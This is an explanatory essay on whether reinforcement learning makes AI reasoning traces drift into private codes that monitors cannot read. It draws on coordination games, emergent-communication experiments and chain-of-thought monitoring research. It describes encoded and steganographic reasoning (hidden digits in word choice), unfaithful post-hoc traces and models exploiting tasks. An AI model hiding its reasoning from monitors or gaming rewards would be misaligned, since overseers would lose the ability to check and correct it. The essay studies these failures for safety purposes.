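# Private conventions in AI reasoning traces trained by reinforcement learning

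## Reasoning traces, outcome rewards and the question about conventions

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. For example, if a model is asked how much Sarah spends on three notebooks at 4 dollars each and two pens at 2 dollars each, it may first write that the notebooks cost 12 dollars and the pens cost 4, then answer 16. This trace is only a sentence long, but a trace for a hard programming task can run to many thousands of words.

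Developers get models to write long, useful traces mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. Success usually depends only on the final answer, so the trace can take any form. Researchers have therefore asked whether traces will stay in ordinary language or turn into private codes that the model can use but nobody else can read. Similarly, artificial agents that learn to cooperate by practising only with one another tend to settle on arbitrary signals, which fail with a new partner. Research on zero-shot coordination studies why this happens and how to train agents to avoid this.

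### Why anyone reads the trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, makes the case for reading traces. Its argument starts from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each token (a word or a piece of one) up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can return from the upper layers to the lower ones only when the model writes a token, which enters the bottom layer on the next step. Any long enough chain of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the written text, which works as the model's memory for intermediate results.

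A monitor, usually another AI system, can read the trace and flag suspicious passages, and the developer can then block the action or look more closely. Models have been surprisingly frank in their traces, and some wrote "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their tasks. Korbak and colleagues argue that such monitoring can work because models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks and often do so on easier ones out of habit, though that habit may not last.

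Korbak and colleagues' central claim is that transformers must use the trace as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand the trace by default. The first part follows from the architecture. The second depends on the model's early training on enormous amounts of human text, which inclines it to use words roughly as people do. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle use tokens with "completely different meanings" that nobody can decode. They also warn that the opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning could disappear if developers scale up training on outcomes alone, train the trace directly to look good, or switch to architectures that reason in strings of numbers without writing anything down.

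Later work divides the problem further. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts monitoring failures into missing information, information that is present but illegible, and mistakes by the monitor. It treats missing information as particularly acute, because a trace that adds nothing to the prompt cannot help any monitor. Separately, it warns that recent models can do more without a trace, which casts doubt on the future of monitoring. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise scores legibility separately from coverage, which is roughly how much of the necessary reasoning the trace contains. Private codes are a problem of legibility, which always depends on the reader, so a trace that no human can understand might still make sense to another model.

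### What the reward sees

Suppose a model makes three attempts at the question about Sarah. In the first, it works through the prices in full sentences and answers 16. In the second, it writes only "12, 4, 16" and answers 16. In the third, it writes a fluent, well-organised paragraph but makes an addition error and answers 14. Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares each final answer with the correct one and assigns rewards of 1, 1 and 0, regardless of how the reasoning is written. Training then makes the text of both successful attempts more probable and the text of the failed one less probable.

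Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put this in a formula. Write $x$ for the question, $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the correct answer. Training tries to raise the model's probability of giving $y$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum runs over every possible trace. Each trace's contribution depends only on how likely the model is to write it and how likely the correct answer is to follow, with no separate term for whether it is in English.

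Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, trains the model to imitate worked examples, including their traces. The model receives a small penalty wherever it gives the example's next word a low probability. If the example about Sarah uses full sentences, a model that favors "12, 4, 16" scores badly even though its answer is correct. SFT therefore ties the trace to the language of the examples, so a model trained on oddly written traces learns to write oddly.

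Real training involves influences that the formula leaves out. The same weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) produce both trace and answer, so Korbak and colleagues expect that training answers to please people will also put some pressure on the traces. Developers may add penalties for length or style. The model also starts with a habit of using human-like language, which RLVR by itself does not push it to keep or drop.

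### Conventions and their parties

Calling a trace a "code" suggests that somebody designed it, so "convention" is a better word. Most philosophers start from David Lewis's account of convention in *Convention* (1969). One of his examples is driving. Drivers care little whether they keep left or right, provided the others do the same. In the United States everyone keeps right because everyone expects everyone else to. On Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in behaviour is a convention if the members of a group conform to it, expect each other to conform, and prefer to conform if the others do.

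Lewis's full definition also requires an alternative, incompatible with the existing regularity, that everyone would prefer to follow if the others did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) identifies this requirement as the source of arbitrariness. Eating and sleeping are not conventions because they have no such alternative. In the foreword to Lewis's book, the philosopher W. V. Quine described the central idea as "a certain indifference": the syllable "big" could have meant "small" for all anyone cares. The indifference need not be perfect. American police fine people for driving on the left, but Lewis still counts keeping right as a convention, because a sensible driver would keep left if everyone else did, despite the police.

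Conventions can arise without any agreement. Lewis borrows from David Hume the example of two people rowing a boat, who fall into a rhythm and keep it easily, though they could hardly describe it. They repeat what worked last time, and each repetition makes the next more likely. Reinforcement learning has a similar loop. If an odd word happens to appear in successful attempts, training makes the model more likely to write it and to respond to it in the way that led to the reward.

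Lewis's definition requires more knowledge than anyone needs to attribute to a neural network. The parties must know about the convention, know that the others know, and so on. Tyler Burge, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagined an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. Burge argued that its members still follow conventions, because their language arose by historical accident and they could have learned another with about the same effort. Burge's version applies to trained models without any assumptions about what they know. Other philosophers, among them Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor, hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees. In a reasoning trace, for example, shortening "notebook" to "nb" is less arbitrary than calling it "zq".

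Driving on the right is a public convention, which a visitor can quickly learn by watching traffic. A private convention is one that a model shares with its training partners, or with itself, and that outsiders do not know. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, apply Lewis's idea to trained agents and describe conventions as what breaks when an agent meets a partner it did not train with. Researchers look for this breakage by comparing scores from self-play and cross-play. In self-play, an agent works with copies of itself or with partners from its own training. In cross-play, researchers pair agents from separate training runs and give them no chance to adapt. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use a game in which a lit lamp can mean "cat" or "dog", and either meaning earns full marks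 as long as both agents use the same one. Good self-play scores with poor cross-play scores suggest a private convention. However, Fukushima and Puphal point out that researchers cannot tell from the drop in score what the convention was or where the agents used it.

With a reasoning trace, it is less obvious who the partners are. The closest is the same model a little later, for example when it reads back a subtotal it wrote a hundred words earlier. The writer and reader have the same weights, so they have always trained together. Another partner is the model when it writes the answer, because it has to get a result from whatever the trace contains. Sibling runs, which start from the same model and train on the same problems but with different random choices, are more distant. They share the model's starting habits but have never trained with it, so they help to show whether a code comes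 from the common starting point or from one particular run.

A model may work with agents it has trained with or with agents it has not. Hayler and colleagues note that a company may tune its models to work well with copies of themselves, for instance when one model assigns subtasks to others. They also note that coding tools already combine agents from different companies, which have not trained together. The monitor that reads a model's reasoning trace has usually not trained with the model either, and plain RLVR does not lower the model's reward when the monitor fails to understand the trace.

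### Three separate claims

The worry about private codes contains three claims, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others.

- **Drift:** during training, traces move away from ordinary language.
- **Arbitrariness:** where they end up is one option among several, and another code would have served as well.
- **Specificity:** the code belongs to one model or one training run, so outsiders cannot read it.

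The invented trace "nb 3x4=12, pens 2x2=4, tot 16" is not how people talk, but it shows only language drift. Sullivan and Koller measure drift by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution is from another, here the model's output and human language. A model that always wrote such notes would score higher on that measure than one that wrote sentences. Any student could still read the notes, because the abbreviations come from the words they stand for and the symbols are in every schoolbook. If training penalizes long traces, most runs would probably shorten them in roughly this way.

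Another invented trace reads "harbor 12 harbor 4 velvet 16". In this training run, "harbor" has come to mark a subtotal that the model still has to add, and "velvet" a finished total. Neither word's ordinary meaning is related to this use. In a sibling run, the two words could have swapped roles and the model would have earned exactly the same rewards. If the model from that run were given this trace, it would take 12 for a finished total and might well answer 12. All three claims hold here. A person could still guess what the words mean because the sum is so easy, but not if the trace had forty intermediate results and a dozen such words.

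Arbitrariness is the hardest of the three to test. If researchers swap "harbor" and "velvet" in a trace and return it to the model that wrote it, the model will probably get the answer wrong. This doesn't prove that the model needed those particular words, just as a crash caused by one American driving on the left doesn't prove that the whole country couldn't have driven on that side. A fair test changes the words for both writer and reader, which in practice requires another training run or relabelling everything the model writes and reads.

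Some of these claims can also be true without the others. Two sibling runs might both use "harbor" because the model they started from already tended to use the word. The code would then be arbitrary, but the siblings could read each other's traces. There may also be no code at all, since useless words can accumulate in the trace if the reward ignores it. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment that the evaluation group METR found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, with lines such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". Nobody can tell just by reading the fragment whether those words helped the model reason.

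### Neighbouring problems

Several other failures make traces untrustworthy without involving a private convention. The most familiar is the unfaithful trace. Suppose the question about Sarah mistakenly includes the answer, 16. The model copies it, then writes out correct arithmetic as if it had done the sum. The words have their normal meanings, but the account of where the answer came from is false. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, call this post-hoc rationalisation. They distinguish it from internalised reasoning, in which the model computes the answer inside its layers while writing something irrelevant. Earlier researchers had trained models to do this while writing rows of dots.

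Their remaining category, encoded reasoning, covers traces that the model does use, but through "conventions embedded in the CoT that go beyond normal meaning". It includes both private conventions and deliberate concealment, such as a fluent paragraph in which the choice between "so" and "thus" carries a hidden digit. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, separates the two. It classes compressed sentences, mixed languages and invented vocabulary as linguistic drift, and limits steganography to text that looks readable but hides a second meaning. A concealed message may well depend on a private convention. But a model can write "harbor 12" without any motive to hide anything, and a monitor can at least tell that it does not understand the phrase.

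Liu and colleagues distinguish their categories by removing or replacing the trace. If the model answers just as confidently without the trace, it did not need the trace. If it does as well with an irrelevant text of the same length, the content did not matter. If a paraphrase with the same ordinary meaning ruins the answer, the model was relying on the exact wording, as it would if the trace were in code. They tried this on models they had deliberately taught, by supervised fine-tuning, to write in a fixed codebook, so the experiment tests a way to detect a code, not whether reinforcement learning produces one. Sensitivity to paraphrase also doesn't distinguish an accidental code from a deliberate one.

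The differences also affect what anyone can do about a bad trace. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate strange reasoning into text that a monitor can use. That might work for "harbor" and "velvet", but it would not help with an unfaithful trace, which is already in plain English, or with a row of dots, which contains nothing to translate.

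## How agents rewarded together settle on arbitrary codes

Private conventions are easiest to understand in games small enough to solve on paper. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use one with ten levers in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each pull a lever without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, they share a reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

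When two agents practise this game together, self-play training raises the pair's own average score, so it steers them towards any one of the nine 1-point levers. If both happen to pull the fourth lever early on, training makes each of them more likely to pull it again, and soon they do so every time. Training never settles on the 0.9 lever, because the pair can always score higher with another.

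An agent from another training run will also have settled on a 1-point lever, but chance determines which one. The two agents therefore match about one time in nine and average $\tfrac{1}{9} \times 1 \approx 0.11$ points. Hu and colleagues repeated the training with 30 random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's chance events). Self-play agents earned the full point with the partners they had trained with but failed with agents from other runs.

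With a stranger, the 0.9 lever is the better choice. The levers have no names that both players know, so any argument for pulling one of the 1-point levers applies equally to the other eight. Players can identify only the 0.9 lever from the rules alone. Two strangers who both see this earn 0.9, about eight times what they would get on average by picking at random among the 1-point levers.

Whether the 0.9 lever is the better choice depends on the stranger. A partner trained by self-play will never pull it, so choosing it earns nothing, while a random 1-point lever earns 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever becomes the better choice once more than about 11% of strangers would pull it. Hu and colleagues assume that the stranger has also prepared to play with strangers. People often have extra help with coordination. In Thomas Schelling's puzzle, for example, friends who lose each other in New York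 and must guess where to meet can think of a famous landmark, but the lever game has no equivalent.

The nine levers are interchangeable because of the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of signals, actions or states that leaves the rewards of a task unchanged. Swapping two 1-point levers is a symmetry, and swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Write $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for the average score when the players follow strategies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and $\phi$ for a symmetry. Then

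$$J(\phi(\pi_1), \phi(\pi_2)) = J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

If both players relabel in the same way, their score doesn't change, so self-play doesn't favor any one labelling. If only one of them relabels, the score becomes $J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))$, which can drop from 1 to 0 in the lever game. Pairing agents from separate runs has much the same effect.

### Cat and Dog

In the lever game, the agents only have to make the same choice. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced Cat and Dog, a game in which one agent can also signal to the other. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. Hayler and colleagues, who later gave the game to language models, describe the payoffs, which both players share. Alice can end the game for 1 point, give up 5 points to remove the wall, turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off. Turning the light on or leaving it off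 loses no points. Bob then sees the light, and also the animal if the wall is gone. He can take a safe 0.5 points or guess the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

A pair that can practise will use the light. There are two ways to do so:

| | Bob takes "on" to mean cat | Bob takes "on" to mean dog |
|---|---|---|
| Alice turns the light on for cats | +10 | −10 |
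| Alice turns the light on for dogs | −10 | +10 |

Either code scores 10 when both players use it. A mismatched pair always gets the animal wrong and scores −10, which is worse than the average of 0 from blind guessing. Players who trained separately and are then paired match half the time, so they also average 0.

Removing the wall earns $-5 + 10 = 5$ with any sensible Bob, because he only has to name the animal in front of him. If Alice thinks Bob shares her code with probability $q$, using the light earns $10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$ on average. That beats 5 only if $q$ is above three quarters, and with a stranger $q$ is one half.

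Hu and colleagues (2021) trained ten pairs of agents by self-play, then matched each run's Alice with every run's Bob. About half of the pairings scored +10 and the others scored −10. Agents trained by off-belief learning, their method for preventing such codes, removed the wall and scored 5 with every partner.

### How a code takes hold

Neither player in Cat and Dog has to plan a code. A little algebra shows how one emerges, if we leave out the wall and the safe options and look only at the light. Let $x$ be how much more often Alice turns on the light for cats than for dogs. If she does so for every cat and no dog, $x = 1$, and if she does the opposite, $x = -1$. Let $y$ be how much more often Bob guesses "cat" when the light is on than when it is off. Bob is then right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + xy)$, and the average reward is

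$$J = 10xy$$

Before training, both numbers are close to zero. Suppose Alice turns on the light for 52% of cats and 48% of dogs, so that $x = 0.04$, and Bob ignores it. The pair earns nothing on average, but Bob would do slightly better by guessing "cat" more often when the light is on, since each unit of $y$ is worth $10x = 0.4$ points. Training therefore pushes $y$ above zero. Alice then gains by using the light more consistently, because each unit of $x$ is worth $10y$ points. Growth in either number increases the reward for raising the other, until $x = y = 1$ and the light always means "cat".

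If Alice had started with 48% of cats and 52% of dogs, the same steps would have led to $x = y = -1$ and the same 10 points. If the two players start with opposite leanings and learn equally fast, they settle on the code favored by the stronger leaning. They could stay without a code only at exactly $x = y = 0$, which is unstable. Hu and colleagues (2021) describe self-play similarly, with each agent adapting to its partner's random biases.

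The formula contains only Alice's and Bob's habits. A third person's expectation that "on" means "dog" has no effect on the reward, so training does not tend to move towards it. When Alice meets a Bob from another run, their score is still $10xy$, but his $y$ may be $-1$.

The formula also implies that nearly all runs would end with the same arbitrary code if every Alice began with a strong habit of turning on the light for cats, say $x = 0.5$.

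### The gap between self-play and cross-play

The self-play and cross-play scores put a number on this failure. For $n$ separately trained pairs, let $\pi_i^1$ and $\pi_i^2$ stand for the two players from run $i$. The two scores are then

$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J(\pi_i^1, \pi_i^2) \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)$$

The gap between self-play and cross-play scores (SP minus XP) is 10 points in Cat and Dog and about 0.89 in the lever game. Both are toy games designed to have interchangeable codes. Hanabi, a card game that people play for fun, is a fairer test.

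Hanabi players work as a team and see everyone's cards except their own. The cards come in five colours and are numbered 1 to 5. The team has to play each colour in ascending order and can score at most 25. A player can use one of a few shared tokens to give a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. The team loses one of its three lives each time someone plays a card out of order.

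If your partner points out a green card, you know it is green because the rules guarantee it. Hu and colleagues (2021) call this grounded information. If you have both agreed to give colour hints only about playable cards, you can also infer from the hint that the card is safe to play. This is a convention, but the hint is still about the card it points at.

In one mismatched pair of self-play agents that Hu and colleagues (2020) examined, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood "play your second card". *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which hinting "blue" tells the partner to play the leftmost card. Such hints have more to do with a card's position than its colour. Swapping colours throughout the deck leaves the game unchanged, so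 a code that gives each of the five colours its own meaning has 119 equally good alternatives. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls these codes "handshakes".

The twelve self-play agents in the 2020 experiment averaged 23.97 points with their own partners and 2.52 with each other. Conventions help a team that shares them, but agents that Hu and colleagues later trained by off-belief learning to play without any conventions still averaged 20.92.

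The drop to 2.52 is so large partly because the twelve agents differed in network design as well as in random seed. Hu and colleagues compared another self-play agent with runs that differed only in their seeds, and it scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 in cross-play. But 20 people from a board game club averaged only 9.15 points with it and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by other-play, which shuffles the colours during training, so their lack of skill can't explain the low score. Similar runs can evidently share habits that people find hard to follow, so good cross-play between them doesn't show that an outsider can read their code.

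Yu and colleagues trained 30 Hanabi agents, ten with each of three algorithms, and tested all 900 pairings over 10,000 games each. For every pairing, they also estimated how often the new partner would make the same move as the agent's training partner. Pairs scored higher the more often these moves matched, and the relationship was almost linear, with correlations from 0.874 to 0.905 depending on the algorithm.

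In a still smaller version of Hanabi, self-play runs split between two codes. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, describe a game in which one player sees which of two hands the dealer has dealt and sends one of two signals. Two other players must then both choose the action that fits the hand. Everyone gets 1 point if they do and nothing otherwise. They ran self-play 30 times from different random starting points, using an algorithm best known from poker. Some runs settled on one meaning for the signals and some on the other. Players from incompatible runs miscoordinated, and in the worst pairings they lost almost the whole point.

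In the same paper, separate self-play runs of a three-player poker game produced strategies that lost very little when they played each other. For two-player games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss, theory even guarantees that a self-play strategy will do no worse on average against an unfamiliar opponent, if training has reached an equilibrium. Private codes are a risk when players cooperate, because each gains by adapting to the other's quirks, whereas opponents have no reason to help each other's signals work.

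### Codes invented from nothing

In Cat and Dog and in Hanabi, the designers decide which signals exist. Around 2017, several groups gave agents a set of meaningless symbols and rewarded them for solving tasks together. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, placed agents in a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. An agent might have the private goal of getting another agent to a particular landmark, and all the agents shared the reward. At each step an agent could move and, for a small penalty, utter one of at most 20 symbols. The agents used identical copies of a small neural network.

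The symbols came to stand for landmarks, for actions such as "go", and for individual agents. Which symbol stood for what was arbitrary, but the agents combined them sensibly. They usually put "go" first, because the listener could then start moving before it heard the destination. If there was only one landmark, they developed no symbol for it.

An observer could work out such a code by comparing the symbols with the agents' movements. The code was regular partly because Mordatch and Abbeel penalised large vocabularies and trained the agents on many different situations at once, which encouraged them to reuse words in new combinations. They also rewarded agents for guessing one another's goals from their utterances, which favoured clear messages.

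Without such pressure, codes may be far less orderly. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Satwik Kottur and colleagues had one agent question another about two attributes of an object. With 64 symbols each, the agents answered perfectly for the objects they had trained on but got both attributes right for only 25.6% of new objects, because they had in effect memorised a code for the familiar ones. In a setting with a much smaller vocabulary, the agents combined symbols systematically and got both right for 74.4% of new objects. A systematic code was among the best solutions in every setting, but the agents tended to find others that earned the same reward.

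### Codes that begin as English

These agents had no exposure to human language, so it is unsurprising that they did not use one. A language model, however, starts with strong tendencies learned from human text, which in the light game corresponds to starting with $x$ far from zero. Experiments from 2019 and 2020 tested whether such a start is enough to keep the messages readable.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, turned translation into a cooperative game. One agent translated a French sentence into English, and another translated the English into German. The researchers first trained both on ordinary translations. They then trained the two together, rewarding the French-to-English agent only for how probable the correct German sentence became, so the agent could earn the reward even if its message wasn't English.

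The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. The researchers also had to limit message length because the first agent tended to repeat the same word.

In one control experiment, they froze the French-to-English agent and trained only its partner. The German score still reached 22.37, and the English stayed as it was. About three quarters of the improvement therefore required no change in the messages. This suggests that drift added only the remaining two points, and the agents drifted anyway because the reward did not penalize losing the English.

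Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested agents' messages on people. A speaker saw two similar cartoon scenes and described one of them, and a listener had to pick the right scene. Some speakers invented a code from scratch, while others started as models that wrote English captions. Most of the results below come from speakers that trained together with a listener. The captioning model without reward training is a baseline, and guessing would score 0.50.

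| Speaker | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Captioning model, no reward training | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Captioning model tuned by reward | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Reward and captioning trained together | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Frozen captioning model, reward only picks the caption | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Agents communicated most successfully with the invented code, but it was useless to people. Reward tuning made the English-speaking agent slightly better at communicating with its own listener and much worse at communicating with people. A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original wording, recovered less than half of the performance lost with people.

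Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish several kinds of drift. In structural drift, the grammar breaks down. One tuned speaker described a picture with "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. The researchers measured structural drift by the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the message. In semantic drift, the sentence is grammatical but the words no longer fit the picture, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. They measured semantic drift by the probability that a captioning model assigns to the message given the picture.

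Pragmatic drift is harder to notice because the sentence may be fluent and true, but the agents understand something by it that a person would not. To isolate this, Lazaridou and colleagues had the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the picture. In one test, it chose "Mike has a hat" although Mike had a hat in both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the trained listener picked the right one. The researchers could not say what the agents had agreed on, but they suggest that the sentence might have come to mean that the hat was yellow, or that the picture was darker.

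They also varied which parts of the two agents they trained. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, the listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When it also adjusted both agents' vision networks, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The effect is modest, but it means a private convention can exist without visible language drift. Tests of fluency or truth would not detect it, because a person wrote every sentence.

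### What researchers tried against drift

The most direct remedy was to reward English. Lee and colleagues added two terms to the reward for the message $m$:

$$R = \log p(\text{German} \mid m) + \beta_1 \log p(m) + \beta_2 \log p(\text{image} \mid m)$$

The middle term comes from a language model and is high when the message looks like ordinary English, regardless of its meaning. In the paper's example, agents could convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" with a sentence about democracy and still satisfy this term. The last term is a form of grounding, which ties words to something outside the conversation. Each sentence in the data was paired with a photograph, and a separate model scored how well the message matched that photograph.

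With a language model trained on Wikipedia text, the middle term alone brought the English score back up from 12.38 to 21.63. Grounding the messages in photographs as well raised it to 23.65, but grounding without the language model reached only 14.20, perhaps because a message can identify a picture without being good English. The German score also improved, to 27.87 with both terms, so making the messages readable did not hurt the agents' performance on this task. The constraints may have made a good solution easier to find among the many possible messages.

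Another approach was to keep part of the system fixed. Lazaridou and colleagues had a frozen captioning model propose 20 captions and let the reward influence only which one the speaker chose. People understood the best of these speakers 86% of the time, more often than the original captioning model. The researchers also tried replacing the speaker's training partner with a fixed listener, already trained to understand accurate human captions. Similarly, if Bob's $y$ stays fixed in the light game, Alice can earn points only by adopting his code. With the fixed listener, success with people rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for the tuned speaker with a KL penalty, but fell slightly for the speaker trained on reward and captioning together.

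In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) start with a student agent that already speaks the language. In every round they copy the student, train the copy to do the task better, which lets it drift a little, and then have the student imitate the copy's messages. The student itself never trains on the reward. The method reduced drift and improved task scores in both a toy signalling game and a translation game. The idea resembles a theory of how human languages became systematic. In Mordatch and Abbeel's summary, each generation hears only a limited number of sentences and has to infer the rest, which favours regular patterns.

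A related method keeps training agents on human examples while they practise the task. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) combines this method with the teacher and student. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, points out that human languages drift too, as speakers adapt to each other's conventions. The remedies aim to prevent drift away from the language of the people who have to read the messages.

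These early experiments used small models. The translation agents of Lee and colleagues had a single layer of 256 units and had learned English from a collection of translated talks, whereas current models are trained on a large part of what people have published. Models trained on that much text may drift less, or may need much more reward training before they drift. But *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) still lists language drift among the risks of tuning a language model for reward, and recommends freezing some of its layers, restricting how much training can change the others, or adding a divergence penalty.

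## Whether a reasoning trace works like a channel between partners

A reasoning model plays both Alice and Bob in Cat and Dog. It writes a trace $z$ for the question $x$, then reads the trace and gives an answer $y$. It uses the same weights for both, so training on outcomes resembles self-play in that each success reinforces how the model wrote the trace and how it read it.

The rewards have a similar form too. In the light game, the average reward depended on Alice's habit multiplied by Bob's. The formula from Sullivan and Koller for the chance of a correct answer likewise multiplies writing by reading, for every possible trace:

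$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The analogy is weak in one respect, because the model still has access to the question when it answers, whereas Bob can't see the animal. The model may therefore not need the trace.

### Swapping the words at both ends

Sullivan and Koller use their formula to study how far traces can drift. The formula also supports an argument about arbitrariness, which they do not make. Take any one-to-one relabelling $\sigma$ of the possible traces, and imagine a second model that writes $\sigma(z)$ wherever the original would write $z$. After reading $\sigma(z)$, it answers as the original would after $z$:

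$$\pi'(\sigma(z) \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x) \qquad \pi'(y \mid x, \sigma(z)) = \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The second model's chance of a correct answer is then

$$\pi'(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi'(\sigma(z) \mid x)\,\pi'(y \mid x, \sigma(z)) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z) = \pi(y \mid x)$$

The relabelling only reorders the terms in the sum over traces, so both models earn the same reward on every question. Similarly, two Hanabi players get the same score if they both swap the same colours.

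Suppose a model is asked whether 391 is prime. The correct answer is "no", because 17 × 23 = 391. For simplicity, let the trace be a single word, "prime" or "composite", and the answer "yes" or "no". The model writes "composite" 90% of the time. It answers "no" 95% of the time after "composite" and 5% of the time after "prime". Its chance of being right is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$. The table shows what happens if the two words are swapped when the model writes the trace, when it reads the trace, or both.

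| | Usual reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| Usual writing | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Swapped writing | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The model with both swaps is as accurate as the original, but a monitor reading its traces as ordinary English would conclude that it usually judged 391 to be prime. Ten interchangeable words would allow 3,628,800 codes, all with the same reward.

This shows that outcome reward cannot favour one code over another, but it doesn't show that training would reach the unusual codes. Let $a$ be the chance that the model writes "composite" for 391, and $b$ the chance that it interprets either word in the usual way. Its accuracy is $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. To move from the usual code to the swapped one in small steps, $a$ has to pass through one half, where accuracy is 0.5 whatever $b$ is. Accuracy would have to fall from 86% to 50% before it could recover, but training on successful attempts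 pushes accuracy up.

A model that starts with no habit either way can adopt a code without first going through a drop in reward, and which code it adopts depends on chance. By this reasoning, arbitrary codes are more likely for steps that have no established name in human writing than for words like "prime", which the model has already learned to use in their usual sense.

### What holds the words in place

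Several features of real models break the symmetry. The most important is pretraining on human text, which gives the model its starting habits. Developers can reinforce these habits with a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, so that training maximises

$$\text{reward} - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A relabelled model gets the same reward but a larger penalty, because it is further from $\pi_0$. In the example with 391, swapping both the writing and the reading produces a KL divergence of about 4.4. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.44, half the reward the model gets on the question. With $\beta = 0.001$ the penalty is too small to matter, and some training runs have no penalty.

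The rest of the conversation also stays in ordinary language, because a user writes the question and a program accepts only the normal form of the answer. If a model swapped the meanings of "12" and "7" in its traces, it would have to read "12" as twelve in the question and as seven in the trace, then translate back for the answer. It would also have to add numbers written in the swapped code, although it learned arithmetic from normal ones. A network might learn to do all this, but it would gain no reward for doing so.

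Models also write traces one token at a time, which rules out many relabellings that the formula allows. The formula treats a trace as a single object, so $\sigma$ could turn the working for Sarah's notebooks into a recipe for soup. The model would have to finish the reasoning before it wrote the first word of the recipe, because it would need to know which working the recipe stood for. On a hard enough problem it can't do this, because the trace is also the working memory that Korbak and colleagues describe, whereas Alice doesn't use her light as working memory. The model could still relabel a trace piece by piece, for example by writing "harbor" for a subtotal, because each piece is still available when the model needs it for the next step.

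Length penalties also break the symmetry, by favouring shorthand such as "12, 4, 16". Anyone who knew about the penalty could predict this drift, so it isn't arbitrary. But the penalty favours "nb" and "zq" equally, and only the model's starting habits favour "nb". Predictable shorthand can still be a problem for a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the researchers compressed traces as one way to make models less monitorable before trying to repair them.

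The habits a model has before reinforcement learning can themselves cause its reasoning traces to drift. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes RLVR on mathematics problems translated into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. During training, the traces reverted to the language that dominated the model's pretraining. A Ukrainian user might no longer be able to follow the reasoning, but the pretraining data determined the new language, and many outsiders can read it.

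### Why reinforcement learning tends to stay nearby

Training is more likely to produce some codes than others, even when they earn equal rewards. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model because the model learns from its own attempts.

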